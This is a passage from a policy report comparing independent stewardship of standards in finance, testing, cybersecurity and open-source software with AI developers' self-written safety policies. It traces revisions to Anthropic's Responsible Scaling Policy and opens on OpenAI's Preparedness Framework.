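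Under its new process (NIST, 2016), NIST publishes drafts for comment, usually for 30 to 90 days, posts the comments with its responses, and gives reasons for every substantive change. When another agency designs an algorithm, NIST names the agency, although the law keeps some NSA employees' names secret. NIST also examines how the designers chose any fixed numbers in an algorithm. Its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology had urged it to hire more experts so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary, and NIST reports that the new process includes the committee's recommendations.

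NIST still has to consult the NSA, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month. Cutting the tie completely would have deprived NIST of useful advice, because the NSA had strengthened at least two earlier standards. It had also pushed NIST to shorten the keys in one of them, for no technical reason that Felten could find. NIST can use such an adviser safely only if its own staff can tell the good advice from the bad. An independent custodian of AI safety tests would need the same ability if it let developers' engineers draft the tests.

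### Libor, a benchmark run by the banks' own association

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. It was managed by the British Bankers' Association, a trade association whose members included the banks that supplied the figures. Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated its own borrowing cost. The association's agent discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Lenders and traders used the result to set payments on contracts worth around $300 trillion, from mortgages to derivatives.

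The banks had two stakes in the answer. They held enormous numbers of these contracts, so a slightly higher or lower rate could make them money. And a bank that admitted to high borrowing costs during a crisis appeared to be in trouble.

Throwing out the extreme estimates gave less protection than it might seem. Suppose sixteen banks submit 3.01%, 3.02% and so on up to 3.16%. The middle eight average 3.085%. If the bank at 3.05% submits 3.20% instead, its estimate is thrown out, but 3.13% moves into the middle eight and the average rises to 3.095%. A bank due to receive three months' interest at Libor on $10 billion would gain $250,000 from that hundredth of a percentage point.

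In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million. Its traders had asked the employees who submitted the bank's Libor estimates for figures that suited their trading positions, and during the financial crisis managers had told those employees to submit low figures so that the bank would look healthier. UBS, Royal Bank of Scotland and Deutsche Bank later paid larger penalties.

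The regulator Martin Wheatley reviewed Libor for the British government and recommended taking it away from the bankers' association. From April 2013 the law made running the benchmark and submitting estimates to it regulated activities. An independent committee then chose a new administrator, the exchange company NYSE Euronext, which bought the business for £1. ICE, another exchange company, bought NYSE Euronext before the handover in early 2014.

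The new administrator also had a commercial interest, because exchanges earn fees when people trade contracts tied to interest rates. But a steward's commercial interest does less damage when it doesn't depend on the result the steward reports. Exchange fees depend on trading volume, so an exchange has much less reason than a bank to want the rate higher or lower on a particular day.

In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's financial market regulators, published nineteen principles for benchmarks.

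| Group | What the principles ask for |
|---|---|
| Governance (1–5) | An administrator with overall responsibility, control over outside contractors, a policy on conflicts of interest, internal controls and an oversight function |
| Quality of the benchmark (6–10) | A sound design, enough real transaction data, an order of preference among kinds of data, an explanation of each result and regular reviews |
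| Quality of the method (11–15) | A published method, consultation before changes, a plan for ending the benchmark, a code of conduct for those who submit data and checks on how the administrator collects it |
| Accountability (16–19) | A complaints procedure, audits, stored records and cooperation with regulators |

Most of these would make sense for an AI safety benchmark with little rewording. The order of preference among kinds of data may be the most useful, because under it an administrator relies on real transactions before anyone's opinion. For AI, that would mean using test results that a second team can repeat before relying on a developer's own estimate of how much its models have sped up research.

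The new administrator could not save Libor, because the benchmark still depended on the judgment of interested parties. Banks had largely stopped making the loans it was supposed to measure, so even honest employees were often guessing. In 2017 Britain's financial regulator announced that it would stop pressing banks to submit estimates after 2021. Most Libor rates ended that year, and banks stopped submitting estimates for the main dollar rates in June 2023. Central banks publish the principal replacements in Britain and the United States, which are based on actual overnight transactions.

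The scandal does not prove that the association's control caused the manipulation, since the banks would have held the same contracts whoever ran the benchmark. It is also harder than it first appeared to tell whether a submission was dishonest. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that an estimate influenced by trading interests could never be genuine. An honest employee might have had a range of reasonable figures to choose from, much as Anthropic has had several reasonable readings of "doubling".

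### Separating standards from testing at Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical products since 1894, and its UL mark appears on appliances throughout North America. For more than a century, it operated as a single nonprofit that both wrote safety standards and charged manufacturers to test products against them. This gave it an incentive to write more elaborate standards, which would bring in more testing work, but also to test leniently, which would keep customers happy.

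In 2012, Underwriters Laboratories moved its testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions. In 2022, it split its nonprofit side into a research institute and UL Standards & Engagement, which writes the standards. UL Solutions listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024.

UL Standards & Engagement, which writes the standards, still controls the testing company through shares that carry ten votes each. It also sold the shares offered in 2024 and received the proceeds of more than $900 million. It therefore gains when the testing company does well, which happens when manufacturers need more tests.

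This is still an improvement in some respects. Income from a large investment makes the standards body less dependent on fees from any one manufacturer. Its committees have to balance manufacturers, users, regulators and other groups under procedures accredited by the American National Standards Institute, a private body that oversees voluntary standards in the United States. Rival laboratories such as Intertek and CSA Group can also test products against UL's standards, so UL Solutions does not get all the extra business that a demanding standard creates. But competition between laboratories also lets customers look for the one most likely to give them a good result, which is the same danger as in the ratings model by Bolton and colleagues.

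No scandal forced this separation, and a wish to raise money and grow the testing business could explain it as well as concern about independence. Without a clear failure beforehand, it is hard to say whether the standards have become more impartial. The history is most useful as a warning that two organisations can have different names, staff and legal forms while one owns a controlling share of the other. Anyone assessing a developer's claim to have handed over a standard should therefore ask who would profit from it afterwards.

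### CVE and the risk of a single funder

Public money avoids some of these conflicts, but a steward with only one public funder can lose all its funding at once. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that people discussing or repairing a flaw know they mean the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has managed the list since 1999 and owns the trademark. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has paid for the list.

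On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. Security teams worldwide risked having nobody to coordinate the numbering of new flaws. CISA extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Several board members announced a new nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, so that the list would no longer depend on one government. In May the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database, which EU law had already required it to build.

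MITRE still had the trademark and the contract after the foundation was set up, so the foundation did not control the list. It could not simply have started a copy either, because two organisations giving different numbers to the same flaw would destroy the main benefit of having a list. A fork of an AI safety standard might face a milder version of this problem, since buyers could no longer compare scores from the two versions.

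CISA argued in September 2025 that the CVE list of software flaws should remain a public service, because software companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their flaws. CISA was defending its own role, but the concern is real. Hundreds of organisations, including Microsoft and Google, already assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. A company reluctant to admit a flaw can be slow to number it, and the person who found it then has to appeal to someone higher in the programme.

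The extension ran out in March 2026, but the list was still taking new entries in November. There is no sign that the American government used its funding to influence what went on the list, so the case shows a danger to the steward's survival but is little help in judging bias. A reserve large enough to pay for a year's work would have turned the emergency into an ordinary budget problem. An AI standards body could face a worse danger, because a government that buys or promotes AI might also have an interest in the body's verdicts.

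### FINRA, a self-regulator under public supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers, is a model for a planned AI standards authority. It was formed in 2007, when the brokers' national association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. Because the industry funds this work, FINRA might seem likely to be captured by the firms it regulates.

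FINRA gets most of its income from fees based on firms' revenues, their trading and the number of brokers they register. It keeps fines out of its ordinary operating budget so that it does not rely on them. Unlike the plants in Gujarat that paid their auditors, a brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA and cannot take its business to a friendlier regulator after a harsh inspection. The industry as a whole can still press for lower fees or weaker rules, but a single firm has little financial leverage.

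FINRA's board must have more governors from outside the industry than from within it. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with three seats for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones. This prevents the largest firms from taking every elected seat, although small firms have complained that the rules still suit their bigger competitors. The board's own nominating committee nominates the public governors, so critics can reasonably question their independence.

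The strongest check on FINRA comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises American securities markets. FINRA has to file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject most of them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, inspect its work and remove its officials. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can change the company's safety policy without anyone else's consent.

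FINRA can fine brokers, suspend them or bar them from the industry for life, but it cannot send anyone to prison. A broker who disputes a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. FINRA's powers go well beyond those the chemical industry's association had under Responsible Care.

Critics say that FINRA is too lenient. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. These figures suggest that discipline leaves many offenders in business, but they do not show that a government agency would have removed more. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes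 advisers' disciplinary records.

Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008, raises the same difficulty. Madoff had held senior positions in the association that became FINRA, and its examiners inspected his brokerage for years without finding the fraud. FINRA said the fraud took place in an investment advisory business outside its powers, although a review for its own board found that examiners had missed opportunities. But the SEC, which did have power over investment advisers, also missed the fraud despite receiving several detailed warnings about Madoff.

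Other critics think FINRA has too much power for a private body. It does not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and it can put a company out of business. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine Securities, a brokerage FINRA was trying to expel, would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI standards body that could force a developer out of the market might face a similar objection unless a public agency reviewed its decisions first.

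Defenders of FINRA answer that it brings in expertise and pays for thousands of staff without taxpayers' money, and that the SEC can correct its mistakes. Nobody can test this directly, because no comparable group of American brokers operates outside the system. Britain offers a rough comparison. It replaced its self-regulating financial bodies with a public regulator, the Financial Services Authority, which took full powers in 2001. The Authority later admitted that it had been too slow to act on signs that banks were submitting false figures for Libor.

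## Case histories from open-source foundations

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone copy, change and share its code. Companies sometimes give a project to an outside foundation because rivals are more willing to build on software that a competitor cannot take away. These gifts are the closest precedent for an AI developer handing over a safety standard, and later disputes have shown how much control some donors kept.

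### What moves when a company donates a project

The Linux Foundation, which houses PyTorch and hundreds of other open-source projects, takes over a fairly standard set of assets from each project. LF AI's *Technical Project Getting Started Checklist* lists the trademark, the website's domain name, the social media accounts and the project's repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit code. Other important assets often end up under someone else's control.

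| Asset | What its holder can do | Who usually holds it after a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark | Decide whose software may use the name | The foundation |
| Domain name | Control the official website and its download links | The foundation |
| Repositories | Decide who can edit the official code | The foundation or the project, with maintainers as administrators |
| Release keys and passwords | Publish a version that users' computers accept as genuine | A few maintainers |
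| Copyright | Offer the code under a different licence | Each contributor, or the contributor's employer |
| Engineers' time | Decide in practice what gets built | The donor and other employers |

Release keys are easy to overlook. Maintainers sign each new version with a secret key or upload it with a password, and users' computers install any version that has the right credentials. A foundation that owned the trademark but not the keys could sue over a bad release but could not prevent it.

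Linux Foundation projects usually leave copyright with contributors. One example is KernelCI, which tests the core of the Linux operating system. Its *Technical Charter* (2026) places the trademarks with LF Projects, a company affiliated with the foundation. The project owns its GitHub accounts and domain names, and contributors keep the copyright in their code. Spreading copyright this widely makes it harder for any one company to change the licence later.

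Some donations are reversible. Under the Academy Software Foundation's *Project Lifecycle*, the foundation returns the trademark and other assets to an early-stage project that it does not renew. This is fair to a small project that failed to find users, but for a safety standard it would be a loophole, since a developer could withhold support from the standard, let it lapse and recover the name.

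When a company donates a project to a foundation, the engineers who know the code best usually keep working for the company. It can steer the project by choosing what they work on, and it can also withdraw them. Meta contributed less to PyTorch after giving it away.

### Charities, trade associations and paid seats

An American organisation that calls itself a foundation may be either a charity or a trade association. Charities, such as the Apache Software Foundation, come under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and must serve the public. Trade associations, such as the Linux Foundation, come under section 501(c)(6) and promote the shared interests of an industry.

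Federal tax law requires a charity that closes to pass its assets to another charitable or public purpose, but sets no such general rule for trade associations. A trademark is therefore somewhat safer with a charity, although the charity can still sell it at a fair price. For a safety standard, the difference in purpose probably matters more. If every AI developer in a trade association found a limit too strict, loosening it would serve the interests the association exists to promote. A charity would at least have to justify the change as good for the public. But tax status does not determine who appoints the board or funds the organization, and a charity can depend on one large sponsor.

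Many Linux Foundation projects get their money from a "directed fund", whose members pay for seats on its board. The charter of LF Edge (2021), a fund for software that processes data close to where devices collect it, makes the fund responsible for raising and spending money, while each project governs itself under its own charter. A company can therefore pay for a board seat without getting a vote on the code, and an engineer can have a large say in the code even if their employer pays nothing.

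### Anthropic's gift of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a shop's order database. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced on 9 December that the company was giving MCP to a new directed fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic had founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had already adopted the protocol.

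MCP is a connection standard, not a safety standard. It has security rules, such as how a user authorises access, but an AI system could follow all of them and still be dangerous. Anthropic also gains when rivals adopt MCP, because tools written for their products then work with Claude. Unlike MCP, a safety threshold can delay a release, so Anthropic's donation of MCP is weak evidence that a developer would give up control of a threshold.

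The Agentic AI Foundation has four tiers of membership.

| Tier | Dues for companies already in the Linux Foundation | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight members | $350,000 | One seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected seat for the whole tier |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | None |
| Associate, for approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies | Free | None, and no vote |

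All eight Platinum places are taken. In its founding announcement, the Linux Foundation (2025) named the holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also listed 18 Gold members, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added another 18 in February. At list prices, the 36 Gold members would together pay $7.2 million and share one seat, while the Platinum members would pay $2.8 million and hold eight seats.

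In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* listed one person from each Platinum member except Block, and one from Shopify for the Gold tier, with an AWS executive as chair. Every director worked for a company with a commercial interest in AI, and none came from a university, a public authority or an AI safety group. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had joined as a Silver member, which gave it no seat. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that total membership reached 190 in May.

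This board does not control MCP's text. When MCP joined, its maintainers wrote that the board would decide on investments, budgets, members and new projects, while each project would keep full autonomy over its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The board has set up a technical committee with one representative from each Platinum member, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* by the board's chair, Nalley (2026). The committee reviews projects that want to join, and the Agentic AI Foundation lists an Anthropic employee as the committee's chair.

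The Model Context Protocol's governance rules give its lead maintainers control over the protocol. They can veto any decision by other maintainers, they have administrator access to all the project's infrastructure, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification. The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic. The project promoted Delimarsky in April 2026, four months after the donation, and made an AWS engineer a core maintainer in the same post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

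Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to these rules. Two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it, and so must LF Projects, the Linux Foundation's affiliate. LF Projects can therefore stop Anthropic's employees from rewriting the rules in their own favour, but it cannot propose a rule that would reduce their power.

When Anthropic donated MCP, it said the project's governance would not change. In practice, the same people would keep making the technical decisions, with the same veto. The donation placed the project and its name under the Linux Foundation's policies and gave LF Projects a say over the governance rules, but it gave no outsider final authority over the protocol.

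The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are meant to limit company influence. Maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The project gives preventing capture as one reason for this. But serving as an individual does not change an engineer's employer, salary or colleagues. KernelCI's charter addresses the problem more directly. Its steering committee members serve one-year terms, and two members who work for the same company share one vote. MCP's maintainers have no term limit, and its rules do not cap how many can come from one company.

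There is a good case for leaving things as they were, because the protocol was changing quickly and its inventors understood it best. The process that the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in July 2025 lets anyone submit a proposal, and lead maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning in public. Rivals seem content so far. OpenAI engineer Nick Cooper is a core maintainer, and in January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly produced an extension that lets tools display charts and forms inside a conversation. Nalley credits the neutral foundation for that cooperation, but he chairs its board and so has an interest in saying so.

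The Agentic AI Foundation's advice to new applicants is less favorable to MCP. *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* warns about projects that are "technically open but effectively controlled by one organization" and calls that arrangement a liability for infrastructure.

### Istio and a separate home for the name

Google had earlier tried moving a trademark without moving the project. Google, IBM and the ride-hailing company Lyft launched Istio in 2017 to manage traffic between the small programs that make up a large online service. In July 2020 Google placed the Istio trademark in the Open Usage Commons, a new organisation that would hold projects' names and logos but not help run them. Two of its six initial directors worked for Google.

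Google argued that users needed clear and fair rules on using the Istio name, and that a specialist body could supply them. IBM objected publicly, saying the partners had agreed at the start to give Istio to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that houses software for running online services. IBM sold products based on Istio, so it had a commercial reason to want Google's influence reduced, but its complaint about the broken understanding did not depend on that.

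The following month Istio's leaders changed the steering committee so that no company could outvote all the others. This change addressed control of the project more directly than moving the trademark had. Google applied to donate Istio to CNCF in April 2022, and CNCF accepted it that September. The trademark then went to the Linux Foundation.

Google and IBM disagreed over who should hold Istio's assets, although nobody had yet misused them. IBM had to build a business on Istio years in advance, so it cared about what Google could do later, much as investors in North and Weingast's account cared about what a ruler could revise. An AI developer that placed its benchmark's trademark in a separate trust but kept control of the questions and scoring would probably face the same objection.

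### NATS and the trademark that never moved

NATS is software that programs use to send messages to one another. Derek Collison created it and runs Synadia, the company that does most of the work on it. Synadia gave NATS to CNCF in 2018 and tried to take it back in 2025. Its lawyers demanded the nats.io domain name and the GitHub repositories within two weeks.

Synadia wanted to publish future versions of the NATS server under the Business Source License, which CNCF's rules do not allow. This licence lets anyone read the code but restricts commercial use for a fixed period, typically two to four years, after which the code becomes open source.

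The dispute was possible because Synadia had never transferred the NATS trademarks to CNCF. CNCF's charter requires donors to make this transfer, and according to CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), Synadia had promised in writing to do so. A separate dispute with Major League Baseball, whose Washington Nationals are nicknamed the Nats, delayed the transfer. After that dispute ended, CNCF paid Synadia $10,000 towards its legal costs, but Synadia kept the trademark registrations.

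Collison confirmed the payment in Runtime's *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage* but said Synadia had believed it did not have to transfer the trademark until NATS reached CNCF's most advanced stage. CNCF took about five years to notice that it did not have the trademark. Its chief technology officer told Runtime that the foundation had more than 200 projects and had assumed its members would follow the rules.

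Synadia also had a reasonable grievance. Collison (2025) wrote in *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io* that Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97% of contributions to the server. The most active contributor who had never worked for either company ranked 22nd. Some organisations that relied heavily on NATS had stopped paying for support because the free software worked so well. CNCF pointed out that more than 700 other organisations had contributed and that it had spent over $90,000 on security audits. Both accounts can be accurate, because hundreds of organisations can each contribute very little.

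CNCF refused the demand and asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations. Within about a week of the quarrel becoming public, Collison told Runtime that the damage was not worth it for anyone. On 1 May 2025, CNCF (2025) and Synadia announced that Synadia would assign both registrations to the Linux Foundation. CNCF kept the domain and repositories, and Synadia could still make a proprietary version under a new name. Grafana, another software company, had left a CNCF project that way in 2022, turning a copy of the database Cortex into a product called Mimir.

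CNCF could refuse Synadia's request for the domain and the repositories because it already held them. The trademark let Synadia start a dispute but not take over the project, since CNCF could keep publishing the code from the address users knew. If Synadia had also kept the domain and repositories, it could have changed the licence, and CNCF could only have objected afterwards. No court ruled on who owned the name, and public anger probably hastened the settlement.

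Synadia's engineers were its strongest remaining asset. CNCF was already asking for new maintainers during the dispute, and without Synadia, CNCF might have kept a famous name for software that few people were improving.

### RubyGems and the steward without the keys

Ruby Central is a charity that supports users of the programming language Ruby. It runs RubyGems.org, where they download shared packages of code called gems. A small group of maintainers, some of them part-time contractors for Ruby Central, looked after the software behind the site and a related tool called Bundler. In September 2025 Ruby Central took control of the GitHub accounts, and the maintainers quit.

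Ruby Central and the RubyGems maintainers agree on much of what happened but not on who had the right to do it. Tsai (2025), in *Ruby Central Takes Over RubyGems*, quotes Ellen Dash, one of the maintainers, who wrote that on 9 September a fellow maintainer, without warning, renamed the group's GitHub enterprise account after Ruby Central, added its open-source director Marty Haught, and removed everyone else. On 18 September Haught revoked the membership of all the administrators on the maintainer teams. The maintainers held that the projects were theirs and that running the download site did not make Ruby Central the owner of the code.

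Ruby Central's side comes mainly from *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026). Richard Schneeman, who joined Ruby Central's open-source committee a month after the removals, spent more than 20 hours on interviews and following up leads for it. The report centres on André Arko and Samuel Giddins, two maintainers who were giving up roles at Ruby Central. In August 2025 they released a new Ruby tool resembling a project on Ruby Central's wish list, and Arko had registered a cooperative connected with it. Ruby Central wanted to end their access to the site's live systems, but Arko and Giddins were among the five people with administrator rights on GitHub, and Haught was not.

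A committee member wrote at the time that Arko could keep contributing code but should not own the repositories, because Ruby Central was ultimately responsible for the service's security. That is a serious argument, since an attacker who got into RubyGems could slip malicious code into software worldwide. But Arko told LWN that he and Giddins had clearly said they were staying on as maintainers, and Ruby Central removed people who had not resigned. It had no written procedure for withdrawing anyone's access. According to the incident report, the first removals happened when they did because somebody mistook a remark for a request.

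Financial pressure made Ruby Central's motives harder to judge. A sponsor had withdrawn a $250,000 pledge, and Ruby Central planned to cut its monthly maintenance budget from $22,000 to $12,000. The Ruby developer Joel Drapper reported that Shopify, a major sponsor, had demanded that Ruby Central take control of the code or lose its funding. heise's *Final Word* records Ruby Central's repeated denials that Shopify or any other sponsor had influenced operational decisions. But Ruby Central's executive director said that sponsors' questions about security had shown the need to close gaps in access quickly.

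According to the incident report, the plan to remove Arko existed by 26 August. This weakens the theory that the removals were caused by a meeting in September with leading figures from Rails, a popular Ruby framework. Sponsors' wishes may still have mattered, because a steward short of money can anticipate what its remaining sponsors want without being told.

Arko had a financial interest too. He had offered to have his consultancy pay for a second on-call engineer, about $48,000 a year, in return for the right to analyse the site's download records to see which companies used which gems. Haught and a committee member worried about handing over personal data. So each side could point to the other's conflict of interest, and no independent body had the authority to decide between them.

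Ruby Central's takeover on GitHub did not give it sole control of the live systems. Its *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* recounts that on 30 September Arko told Ruby Central he could still get into them because nobody had changed a shared password. Ruby Central found no evidence of harm, and Arko (2026) notes in *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central* that three successive audits reached the same conclusion.

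The dispute over the repositories ended in October 2025, when Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the team in charge of the language would take over RubyGems and Bundler (LWN, 2025). Ruby Central kept the download site and continued to share in managing the code. In a later message from Ruby Central, its board accepted that it had acted quickly and had not engaged the maintainers as it should have.

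The legal dispute lasted longer. Arko (2025) offered, on behalf of the former maintainers, to give Matz the Bundler name and logo, and the trademark applications in the United States, the European Union and Japan, once they had settled all claims with Ruby Central. The two sides had still not settled at the end of July 2026, when Arko (2026) wrote that Ruby Central would drop its threat to sue him only if he gave up his trademark claim and any back pay he believed it owed him. Ruby Central had also told him that it was looking for outside money to pay for a settlement.

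The RubyGems dispute complicates the case for independent stewards. Ruby Central was a charity with no rival product to protect, yet the people it paid lost trust in it within days. A written agreement on who owned the repositories and a rule for removing administrators would have been easy to set up before the dispute.

### Terraform and the fork that followed a licence change

The company HashiCorp created Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and other cloud services from written instructions, and never gave it to a foundation. On 10 August 2023, HashiCorp announced that it would release future versions under the Business Source License, which barred companies from using them in products that competed with HashiCorp's own. HashiCorp owned the name and ran the repositories, and outside contributors had signed an agreement giving it broad rights over their code, so it could change the license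 without anyone else's consent.

Several companies that had built businesses on Terraform asked HashiCorp to reverse the change. When it did not, they forked the last open-source version. The fork joined the Linux Foundation in September 2023 under the name OpenTofu, and its first stable release followed in January 2024. Its backers promised to pay for about 18 full-time engineers for five years.

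OpenTofu's developers could copy Terraform's code, but they had to use a new name. HashiCorp also restricted its online registry of add-ons to Terraform users, so OpenTofu's developers built their own. OpenTofu gave dissatisfied users an alternative, but HashiCorp kept the new licence. IBM later bought HashiCorp for $6.4 billion.

Other companies have conceded more. Redis, the company behind a popular database, dropped its open-source licence in March 2024. Amazon, Google and others backed a fork called Valkey within days, and in May 2025 Redis added an open-source licence again.

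### Why forking works less well for a safety standard

The threat of a fork limits how badly a software steward can treat its users. If each of OpenTofu's 18 engineers costs $250,000 a year, the fork costs $4.5 million a year, and it is worth starting once the new licence would cost its backers more than that in total. A steward that knows this has a reason to stop before users leave. Users can also switch one at a time, because a company that moves to OpenTofu can still set up its servers even if all its competitors stay with Terraform.

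A safety standard is useful mainly because many people accept the same one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pass under a well-known standard is worth $10 million in sales to a developer. The steward then weakens the standard, and the value of a pass falls to $8 million because buyers are warier of it. Critics start a stricter fork. A pass under the fork would also be worth $10 million if every buyer recognised it, but only $1 million if a tenth of them did. A developer that can afford only one set of tests will stay with the weakened standard until more than 80% of buyers recognise the fork.

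RubyGems had a mild version of this problem even though it was software. Its former maintainers set up an alternative download server called gem.coop, but heise expected RubyGems.org to remain the central source of packages. Most programmers use the default address in their tools.

The people best able to pay for a fork may also want the wrong changes. OpenTofu's backers were companies that the new licence hurt, and they had the money and skill to respond. When a steward weakens an AI safety standard, much of the harm falls on members of the public, who are scattered and have no engineers to assign to a fork. A stricter standard burdens a few wealthy AI developers, who could easily fund a more lenient version and so, in Lerner and Tirole's terms, shop for a friendlier certifier. The threat of a fork could therefore push an honest steward towards leniency.

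Parts of a safety standard are also hard to copy. An open licence may cover the published text and the testing software, but it does not give the fork's assessors the hidden questions or access to unreleased models. A developer could decline to take part.

A regulator or a large customer could change this balance by naming the fork in its rules or contracts, which would immediately give it wide recognition. Even without that backing, outsiders can use a fork to keep running the old version of a test on released models after the steward has changed it, if the licence allows copying. Anyone could then compare the results to see whether a model that passed the new version would have failed the old one.

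## AI safety standards kept by parties with a stake in them

AI developers write most of the standards used to judge how dangerous their own models are. They publish their revisions, so outsiders can compare each new rule with the one it replaced and with the dates of model releases. Learning why a company made a change is much harder, because the company usually gives the only account of its reasons.

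### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy centred on a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The policy grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, requires stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use to make weapons.

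The last column of the table gives each change's effect on Anthropic's obligations, which is not always how Anthropic described it.

| Version | Earlier rule | New rule | Nearby release | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | 7 days before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Looser |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A threshold for it | The same | Tighter |
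| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | 19 days after Claude Opus 4.6 | Looser |
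| 3.0, February 2026 | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months as well | The same | Tighter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" might refer to researchers' productivity | It refers only to the rate of AI progress | 5 days before Claude Mythos Preview | Clearer, and looser |

The October 2024 revision followed a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. Both explanations are plausible, and the company disclosed the lapses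 itself. But an outside steward could have dealt with a three-day delay by keeping the three-month interval and allowing a few days' grace.

In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard and, within eight days, released Opus 4, its first model under that standard. After the revision, a model's security no longer had to withstand a sophisticated employee trying to steal it. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. However, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed it.

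The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, it had announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out had become difficult and required more subjective judgments than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to set out the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had dealt with them.

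Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the structure of that rewrite. It lists measures the company expects to take whatever its rivals do, and stricter ones that the company recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their precautions.

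Neither promise applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has no duty to do so. It believes that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, though a company that simply did not want to stop alone would give the same reason.

The rewrite also added some checks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the new reports but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It says honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

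Anthropic's description of a policy change can be a poor guide to its size. Anthropic said on its website that the April 2026 clarification of "doubling" did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the policy's own changelog describes the revisions as mostly clarification, with "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Under version 3.4, from July, the company must now disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, but it has to show the fully unredacted version to only 200 employees, instead of everyone with ordinary clearance. It said it narrowed this requirement to protect sensitive information as the company grows.

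### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. It tracked the dangers of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

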